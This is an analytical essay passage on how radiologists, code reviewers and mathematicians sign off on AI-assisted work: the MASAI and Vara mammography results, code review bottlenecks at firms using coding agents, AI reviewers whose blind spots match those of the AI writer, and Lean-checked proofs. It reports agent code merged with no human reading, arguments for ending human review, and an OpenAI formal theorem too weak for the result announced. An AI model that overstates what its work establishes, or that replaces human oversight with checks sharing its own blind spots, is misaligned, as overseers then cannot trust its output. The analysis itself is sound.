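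Hologic also compared speed with accuracy and found almost no relationship. The fastest of the 12 cytotechnologists had a median time of 46 seconds and caught 92.3% of abnormal slides. The slowest had a median of 148 seconds and caught 98.0%, but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones. Another took 116 seconds and caught only 81.3% of abnormal slides.

The comparison is between different people, and some may be fast because they are good at the job. It does not show that an employer could safely make the 116-second reader work at the 46-second pace. Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners is more relevant here because it looked at what happened when examiners got less time. Also, more than 30% of the slides in Hologic's study were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, which may have kept readers alert.

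### How fast radiologists read

The 100-slide cap does not cover the rest of diagnostic medicine. Pathologists who screen smears do not have to count tissue slides toward it, and radiologists have no comparable federal limit. A single limit would work poorly for radiology because a study can be anything from one chest X-ray to a large CT scan.

Breast screening is more uniform. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took about two and a half minutes over each mammogram. At that pace, someone who reads for five hours a day could examine 120. The pace also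 suggests that The Radiology Group's 30-second approvals of CT scans involved very little examination.

AI assistance in that experiment made the radiologists slightly more accurate. They caught 86% of cancers instead of 83%, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy women instead of 77%. Their reading time hardly changed (146 and 149 seconds in the two conditions). *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes Curtis Langlotz, director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, who argues that tools that flag possible findings can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which flags are false. Such a tool may be worth having, but it does not let one radiologist read more studies.

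### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI saved far more time by reducing the number of readings. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

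Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 1.16 readings per woman instead of 2.07.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, but about 85% of the readings beyond the first were removed. Even if the AI had never triggered a second reading, the total number of readings could not have fallen by much more than 50%. A programme that uses double reading could screen nearly 80% more women with the same number of readings, if each reading takes as long as before. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there are no routine second readings to remove.

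Radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. In the full trial, they found 29% more with AI.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting them is the closest screening comes to counting missed errors, although some of the tumours may not have been visible at the time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

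The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because the upper limit of that interval was below 1.20. The result is compatible with a worthwhile reduction in interval cancers, no change or a modest increase.

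Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Together with the interval-cancer rates, the rise in sensitivity implies that radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up afterward. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused trouble. Still, the evidence is now strong that AI can replace most second readings in a programme like Sweden's.

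It is not evidence that AI can also replace the first reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of the program used in MASAI with a newer one. Of the cancers that screening had found, the older version gave 87.1% a score of 10 and the other 12.9% scores of 1 to 9. If nobody had read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, screening would have missed about one in eight of the cancers it caught. The newer version scored only 6.5% of the cancers below 10, but a programme that wanted to have no radiologist read some women's mammograms would still have to set a cut-off much lower than 10.

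### Reports that AI drafts

Another way to save a radiologist's time is to have AI draft the report. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that its First Read tool, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, had received the FDA's breakthrough device designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai, a competitor, announced in November that it had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company faster and closer contact with the FDA while it develops a device, but does not permit the company to sell it.

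How much time a draft can save depends on how a radiologist's work divides between examining images and writing reports. Suppose a study takes four minutes to examine and two to write up. A draft that needed no reading or correction would cut the six minutes to four, and the radiologist could sign 50% more reports. If reading and correcting the draft takes a minute, the gain is 20%. Better drafts cannot raise the gain above 50%, because the study still takes four minutes to examine. A much larger increase in output would suggest that the radiologist is spending less time examining each study.

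Some draft errors are also harder to catch than others. A radiologist who checks each sentence against the images will probably notice if the draft mentions a fracture that isn't there. But if the draft leaves out a small tumour, every sentence may be correct, and checking them will not reveal the omission. The radiologist needs to search the images as if there were no draft, preferably before reading it. Reed Smith's advice on draft readings from abroad is essentially the same.

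### Reports that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 a Berlin company, Vara (2026), announced a European certificate for software that can clear mammograms without a radiologist, which it described as the first such certification in the world for breast screening. The software reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, 2026). All the others still go to at least one radiologist (Pixel Magazine, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*, 2026).

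This could save far more work than MASAI did. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, although the software will clear only those it rates as clearly normal. If it cleared half of 1,000 mammograms and one radiologist read each of the rest, the programme would need 500 readings, compared with 2,000 under double reading and about 1,160 at MASAI's rate. The saving in hours would probably be proportionally smaller, because the radiologists would be left with the harder mammograms.

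A radiologist could sign and accept responsibility for a report on one of the cleared mammograms, but could not claim to have examined the image. The programme would also lose its usual way of noticing mistakes. It could borrow the rule for Pap tests and have radiologists read a random 10% of the cleared mammograms, which would add only 50 readings in this example, but most of the cleared women would still depend on the software alone.

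European certification allows Vara to market the software for this use, but screening programmes have their own rules. The German programme requires two radiologists to interpret each mammogram independently, and would have to change that rule before the software could replace them. In the United States, Aidoc's and Harrison.ai's designations cover drafts, and the billing rules behind Reed Smith's advice still require a radiologist to read the images.

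## Approving code written by AI

No law limits how many code changes one programmer may approve, although American law limits how many Pap slides one person may screen in a day. Each company or open-source project makes its own rules and can change them when its reviewers fall behind. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineering managers, reports that directors began saying in January 2026 that the bottleneck was moving from writing code to reviewing it. Josh King, the technology chief of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev that projects there used to have three or four pull requests open at a time and now have more than 20, and that review has become about half of a developer's job.

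### From pull request to merge

A programmer, or an AI agent working for one, makes a change on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the main version. The pull request shows which lines would change and usually includes the reason. Automated tests run on the change, and the pull request waits for a reviewer.

The reviewer reads the changed lines and as much of the surrounding code as she needs to judge their effect. If something is wrong or unclear, she comments and asks for revisions. The author then revises the change and she reads it again, which they may repeat several times before she approves it. Someone then merges the change, and it reaches users with the next release.

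A change that takes half an hour to read can therefore spend days in review, waiting first for the reviewer and then for the author. Review also takes up the author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work per change between sending it for review and merging it.

Some projects let any colleague approve a change, and others accept approval only from the people in charge of that part of the code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a junior engineer whose project had one authorised approver, a senior engineer who could look at the junior's work about once a week. Drafting faster mostly increased the number of drafts waiting for review.

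Even where anyone may approve a change, not everyone can review it well. A pull request shows the changed lines, but they may break something elsewhere, such as another program that relies on the old behaviour. A reviewer who knows the code may remember that program, while a newcomer will take longer to find it or will miss it. A programmer lent to the billing team from another department therefore adds little review capacity at first.

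### What happened at 655 firms

The most detailed evidence on how companies cope comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineers' work. The data combine code repositories, task trackers and calendars with records of which AI tools each firm used. The November 2026 revision uses data from January 2021 to August 2026. It covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast.

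Firms adopted coding agents at different times, which allows the study to use staggered difference-in-differences. This method compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted yet. If pull requests rose by 50% at the adopter and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect of the agents would be 40 percentage points.

This works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. A firm that reorganised its engineering just as it bought the agents could still distort the result. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including developers who hardly use the agents, so the effect on a regular user is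 probably larger.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the main estimates from the November revision:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
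| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Pull requests rose by much more than finished tasks did, so firms completed about 16% fewer tasks per pull request than before. A task counts as finished when the firm marks it as resolved in Jira, a task tracker, which happens once the code is in use.

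Worse drafts seem to be part of the reason. In the August version of the paper, which covered 718 firms up to March 2026, a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag, in an AI-written summary of that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size, and concludes that adding reviewers may address the wrong cause. More reviewers would still shorten the queue, but a reviewer has to look again after every revision, so poor drafts increase the review time per item while the number of items is also rising.

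The two versions differ somewhat on how much of the extra code turned into finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, but their November estimate is 13.7%. By then the sample of firms had changed and the data covered five more months, during which the agents may have improved. In both versions, finished work rose much less than code did.

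### Did reviewers read less carefully?

Woodruff, who writes about software design, had claimed two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading the November revision and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder". The figures support his retraction better than his new conclusion. Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers spent about as much time on each line as before. Active reviews lasted much longer, but their duration probably includes time spent waiting for authors to revise.

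Still, firms kept up the review time per line while the volume of code grew by nearly half, which is a considerable achievement; the overloaded reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model do the opposite. Firms managed this by moving labour from coding to review. Bug reports per developer didn't rise, although Woodruff points out that these are a poor measure of serious failures and that the paper has no data on outages. He also suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

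Firms can't move programmers from writing code to reviewing it indefinitely. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm can quickly reassign only programmers who know the relevant part of the system. Firms will also eventually run out of coding time to shift to review. After that, drafting code faster won't help, just as a better draft report can't shorten the time a radiologist needs to examine the images.

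Chen and Stratton simulate how this limit could affect software output over the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times its level in the slow-review case. Those figures depend on how fast coding continues to improve, which nobody can know five years ahead, and on whether AI takes over more of the reviewing. At the time of the study, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing.

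Woodruff worries that managers will see the larger number and try to make review look faster, for example by setting targets for how quickly changes merge. Some targets already reward speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Programmers can help meet such a target by becoming more productive, splitting their work into more pieces, or approving one another's changes with less reading.

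### Pull requests with no recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects. All were in public projects that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. About 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no visible human participation.

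Both studies can be right because they looked at different kinds of organisation. A firm in the Jellyfish data pays people to review code and can refuse to merge anything they have not approved, while a GitHub project may have only one volunteer maintainer. Participation was also low for pull requests written by people. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the others.

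Another difference is that Duma and colleagues counted pull requests whether or not the project merged them. Some had no review because the project rejected or ignored them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and found that projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests within a minute and accepted 68.7% of the rest.

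A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that a maintainer can inspect a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Merges within a minute made up 42.9% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 0.1% of those from GitHub Copilot. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Many Codex users probably inspected the code inside the tool before opening the pull request, which therefore has no record of their review. But some may have merged the code without reading it, and their records would look the same.

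The record can also overstate how much humans reviewed. Duma and colleagues counted any human comment as participation, including a "thanks" or an instruction to an agent. Instructions to agents made up 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests.

Records also don't reliably show who wrote the code. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, found that one of its heaviest users of the agent Claude Code had no commits (saved changes) labelled as AI-assisted, because the user's tool had the label switched off. Some of the GitHub pull requests counted as human may therefore contain AI code, even though Duma and colleagues removed more than a thousand that they could identify as containing it.

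It is unclear whether projects are becoming more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. That would suggest the 61% reflects an early phase, since its dataset dates from 2025. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. This sample is small and covers different projects, so it does not refute the downward trend, but it is a reason not to rely on that trend.

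Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

It seems safer not to count the developer who instructed the agent as an independent reviewer for sign-off, even though he didn't write the code and has examined it. If he misunderstood the task when he instructed the agent, he will probably misunderstand it the same way when he checks the result. Payment-card rules require a reviewer other than the author because a second person may notice what the first one got wrong.

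### Making each change easier to review

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' workload is to send them smaller changes. Vaughan (2026) recommends instructing agents to change at most 200 lines per pull request, and cites Bloomberg's agent Pomona as an example. Bloomberg merged 88.2% of Pomona's tiny changes, and half of the agent's pull requests closed in under two hours.

Small changes are often easy, so Pomona's record doesn't show that large changes would do as well if split. Splitting can also add review time. If a reviewer needs five minutes to understand what a change is for, splitting it into ten parts could increase her preparation from five minutes to 50, unless she reads them all together. She may also approve ten parts that look harmless but cause trouble in combination. Splitting makes the most sense when each part is useful by itself and she could reject it without affecting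 the rest.

Woodruff suggests that programmers also generate less code and review it themselves before sending it to anyone else. Reviewers seem to want something similar. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners, who were willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a clear purpose, a limited scope, and evidence that someone had checked them beyond running the automated tests. They also wanted someone to answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

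Authors who meet these conditions take back some of the work that AI let them pass to the reviewer. Some projects now require this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

Such rules slow drafting, which is partly intentional. If a programmer spends ten minutes checking a draft and that saves the reviewer ten minutes, the total hours stay the same. But the work has moved from one of the few people who can approve the change to someone whose time is less scarce, and two people have read the code.

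### Predicting which changes will be costly

Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests would be in the top fifth for review effort, before anyone reads them. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments. They trained the model on 33,707 pull requests by AI agents from 2,807 projects, using facts available as soon as a request opens, such as the number and type of files it changes.

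When the researchers trained the model on older requests and tested it on newer ones, it had an AUC of 0.96. Given a random pair of requests, one that took a lot of effort to review and one that took less, it ranked the first higher 96% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. On projects that were not in its training data, the score fell to 0.83, which is a better guide to what a new user could expect. Ranking requests by the size of the change alone scored 0.93 on newer requests but only 0.65 on unfamiliar projects. A model given the agents' descriptions of their changes did hardly better than chance.

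If reviewers look at the fifth of requests that the model ranks as needing the most review effort, they find 69% of those that actually need a lot. With 200 high-effort requests among 1,000, they would catch 138 and miss 62. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan, and closing any that stall for 14 days. They would make exceptions for large changes that a project needs, such as reorganising its code.

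The paper also proposes sending simple fixes through a fast track, but the model is much less suitable for this. It predicts how much discussion a change will cause, while the signer needs to know how likely the change is to contain a serious error and how much harm that error would do. A one-line change to how a billing system rounds tax might attract no comments and overcharge every customer.

The training data make this worse. A pull request that someone merged without reading has few reviews and comments, so it is recorded as having needed little effort. If maintainers often skip a certain kind of change, the model will predict little effort for such changes, whether or not they are safe. Teams can reasonably use these predictions to decide which drafts to send back for more work or when to schedule a long review, but they should not use them to decide which drafts to approve unread.

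### Requiring a senior engineer's approval

After an outage, a company may allow only its most experienced people to approve AI-generated code. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described such a rule, introduced after AI-generated changes had caused outages, according to Woodruff. The press reported a similar rule at Amazon, but the company denied it.

Senior engineers are more likely to know how a change could affect the rest of the system, so they may well catch more problems. But letting only them approve code reduces review capacity just when the volume is rising. If everyone on a team of ten reviews for an hour a day, the team does ten hours of review. If only its two senior engineers may approve code, each has to review for five hours a day to do the same amount. If the volume then rises by 35.7%, as pull requests did in Chen and Stratton's study, each needs nearly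 seven hours.

According to Pipeline Mag, stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of the slowdown in that study. If so, some of the extra waiting came from limits on who may review, and firms could shorten the wait by applying those limits to fewer changes.

A rule for AI-generated code is also hard to enforce, as Honeycomb's user with the disabled label shows, and it will soon cover almost everything at a company where AI writes most of the code. Reserving senior review for changes that could do serious damage is more practical. Vaughan would never let software approve changes to login systems, billing or the deletion of data. This would help the senior programmer with a hundred changes a day very little, since all of hers affect billing, but colleagues elsewhere in the company could review more of each other's changes.

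### Merging code that no human has read

Some developers would drop human review altogether. Agarwal and colleagues found people arguing that AI reviewers can do the job, or that the agent can check its own work before it finishes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for this at length, citing SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source projects without breaking the projects' own tests. Early systems solved under 2% of the problems, and by late 2025 the best solved more than 70%.

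Some teams that rely heavily on machine checks have also built working software. A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, merged 2,822 of 3,478 pull requests over ten months on a platform that agents had built from the start. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, partly credits the result to a review process in which several agents check each change in ten stages. The platform has been in use since November 2025.

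The best argument for going further is that human review is often weaker than its defenders assume. In the GitHub projects with both human and AI authors, 69.2% of the human-written pull requests showed no human participation in review either. Those that were reviewed typically received only a few comments. An automated check runs on every change without making it wait for a reviewer. If the realistic alternative is a tired programmer with three minutes per change, a team might lose little by giving up her approval and could gain much of the extra output in Chen and Stratton's simulation.

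But neither SWE-bench nor A Place for Mom settles the question. SWE-bench shows that AI can often write a fix that passes existing tests, and a team that merges code unread has to rely on those tests to catch failures. Amplifying found that the share of merged pull requests that added or changed any tests ranged across agents from 17.5% for Google's Jules to 40.8% for Codex. Existing tests may cover some of the other changes, but not behaviour that nobody had thought of when the tests were written.

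A Place for Mom could also keep up its pace with people still reading every change. Its 2,822 merged changes amount to about 13 per working day. At half an hour each, a day's changes would take six and a half hours to review, which two engineers could share.

An engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages and blamed them on AI-generated code, but Woodruff does not say whether anyone had reviewed that code. The study has no outage data, so we can't tell from it how often reading the code would have prevented an outage.

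Programmers may gradually lose their understanding of the system, and this may matter more than faster failures. They learn a system partly by reviewing changes to it, and Agarwal and colleagues describe warnings that developers will stop building this understanding. People who know the code do 82.8% of reviews, which is possible only while a team has such people. If a team merges unread changes for two years and something breaks that the agents can't fix, it may find that nobody can judge a repair. It would also struggle to return to human review.

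How much this matters depends on the software. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani suggests asking what happens if the change breaks something, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype alone, with no users, can reasonably merge code without reading it and rewrite it next week. A billing system handles other people's money, may run for decades, and needs a team that understands it. If its owner still decides to rely on automated checks, whoever approves the change should say so in the approval, because colleagues will otherwise take it to mean that somebody has read the code.

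## Letting AI check the work before a person signs

When a signer has too little time to read every item, software might do some of the reading. AI can look for faults for the signer to weigh. It can also sort the items, clearing the easy ones and passing the hard ones to the signer. For some work, a formal checker can prove that an item has a stated property, so the signer only has to judge whether that was the right property to prove.

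Fault-finding saves no time by itself, because the signer still has to read the item and must also read the AI's comments. Sorting reduces the number of items the signer reads. If AI cleared 90 of the programmer's hundred changes a day, the programmer could go back to spending half an hour on each of the remaining ten. Proof checking reduces the time per item, because the signer reads the statement instead of the proof, which is usually much longer.

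### What AI reviewers find

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments reported defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers also asked a lot of questions, and 31% of their comments on code written by people were attempts to understand it. Such questions can reveal that a well-written change solves the wrong problem, which a search for defects may miss.

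Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from humans. The AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers used about 14,500 from each group but left about 73,000 from AI and 11,000 from people unused. Review conversations that an AI reviewer began about human-written code led directly to a related change 24.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those that a human began.

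AI reviewers therefore find real faults, but someone has to separate them from the false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often label correct code as faulty. At two minutes per suggestion, a person needs about 12 minutes to find one worth adopting. That time is easier to justify for a suggestion that prevents a billing error than for one that improves a variable name.

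Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, or about two rounds instead of 1.76. This figure counts comments, including the agents' own replies, whereas Chen and Stratton measured review time. In one conversation, for example, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't.

### Agents that review their own code

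In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, notes that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded, and the respondents may not be typical.

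In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

AI reviews of AI-written code are less common in public projects, but most come from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The product that wrote the code reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts are minimums because some AI reviews leave no identifiable mark.

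### When the checker shares the writer's blind spots

Suppose an AI writer makes a serious error in 5% of items and a checker misses 10% of errors. Among 1,000 items, 50 contain an error and the checker misses five, so 0.5% of all items reach the signer with an error. This assumes that the checker spots this writer's errors as well as it spots anyone else's. If it has the same blind spots as the writer, it might miss 60% of the errors. Then 30 items, or 3% of the total, reach the signer with an error, six times as many.

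Adding a second copy of the checker hardly helps. Suppose about 28 of the 50 errors fall in the shared blind spots, where the checker misses every error, and it misses 10% of the other 22. The second copy will probably catch the two errors that the first missed outside the blind spots, but it will miss the same 28. If the checkers were fully independent, adding a second would cut the number of missed errors per 2,000 items from five to about one.

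The number of errors left in the signed work also depends on how carefully the signer reads. If she reads everything and catches 80% of the errors that reach her, she misses ten with no AI check, one after the independent checker, and six after the checker with shared blind spots. Even the worse checker helps if she reads as carefully as before. But if she relies on its approval and stops reading, all 30 errors it missed remain, three times as many as with no AI check.

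### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share many errors when they answer questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three older models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched in their rises and falls. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so buying the checker from a different company may add less independence than expected.

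Better models may not solve this either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which larger, more accurate models had more correlated errors.

But a model may notice a mistake in someone else's work that it would have made itself, so checking needs its own tests. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review each other's and their own. The reviewer could not run the code, and submitted a final version:

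| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude left 70% of its own failures unfixed but only 21% of Codex's. It may have a blind spot for its own mistakes, or its failures may have been on the hardest problems, since Codex also fixed only three of Claude's ten. Ten failures are too few to tell. Claude's solutions were worse after Codex had reviewed them (last column), which is a good reason to have AI reviewers report faults to a person instead of rewriting the work.

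Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by an OpenAI model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the OpenAI model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the test doesn't show how often Claude overlooks the kind of error it makes itself.

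A miss rate of 60% is therefore plausible for an AI checking AI work, but it could be much lower or higher depending on the pair of models and the task. Anyone who plans to stop reading some of the items needs to measure the rate for their own case.

### Clearing the easy items

*The End of Code Review* proposes that agents approve most changes. People would handle high-risk changes, new designs, changes that the agents are unsure about, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. To reduce missed errors, the paper recommends running several agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree.

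How well this works depends on how many models must agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If all 15 had been required to agree, with every other question sent to a lawyer, a wrong answer could have got through on at most 1.6% of the questions. However, the lawyer would have had far more questions to read, so the check might have saved little time.

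Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most low-risk changes at the company already ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves. Like Vaughan, Gill would still have an engineer review changes in high-risk areas such as payments.

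Sorting by the type of change, as Gill suggests, is safer than relying on an AI's confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small exploratory test, that models from different companies sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. But sorting would still leave the programmer whose changes all affect billing with a hundred to read each day. If AI checked 90 of them instead, and 5% of those 90 contained serious errors, a checker that missed 10% of the errors would let through nearly one every two days, and one that missed 60% would let through nearly three a day.

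### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians can now sometimes avoid reading a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, describes the 13 million lines of code that Anthropic generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement of the theorem fits on two lines, but reading the code at ten seconds a line would take one person about 18 years of full-time work.

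People still have to check that the statement means what they intend. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that version. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker statement.

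Checking the statement can also be a lot of work. The statement in a recent formal proof about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its most exotic groups. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume so. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* audited its own 26 Lean files and found 13 statements on its pages that claimed more than the files proved.

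People can still have much to do after a computer has checked a proof, as the quantum Yang–Mills proof shows. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, checked by computer in Lean, that a pure form of the theory exists mathematically. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the result before its release. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. According to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, the written version ran to 1,147 pages, and the committee planned to release the Lean proof first.

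The committee accepted the proof in November, after it passed stronger tests than the one OpenAI had proposed. The experts wrote these tests because OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on, a fault that Lean does not check for. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one announced.

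A valid formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. The formal result can hold without the written argument, but someone signing the paper would still have to check that argument.

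The kernel itself can be wrong. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that after AI agents found bugs in Lean's kernel in August 2026, its developers added four more kernels that can recheck a proof. Claude wrote one of them in Lean and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. To get the independence that two AI reviewers may lack, the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust, because the same compiler bug is very unlikely to occur in both.

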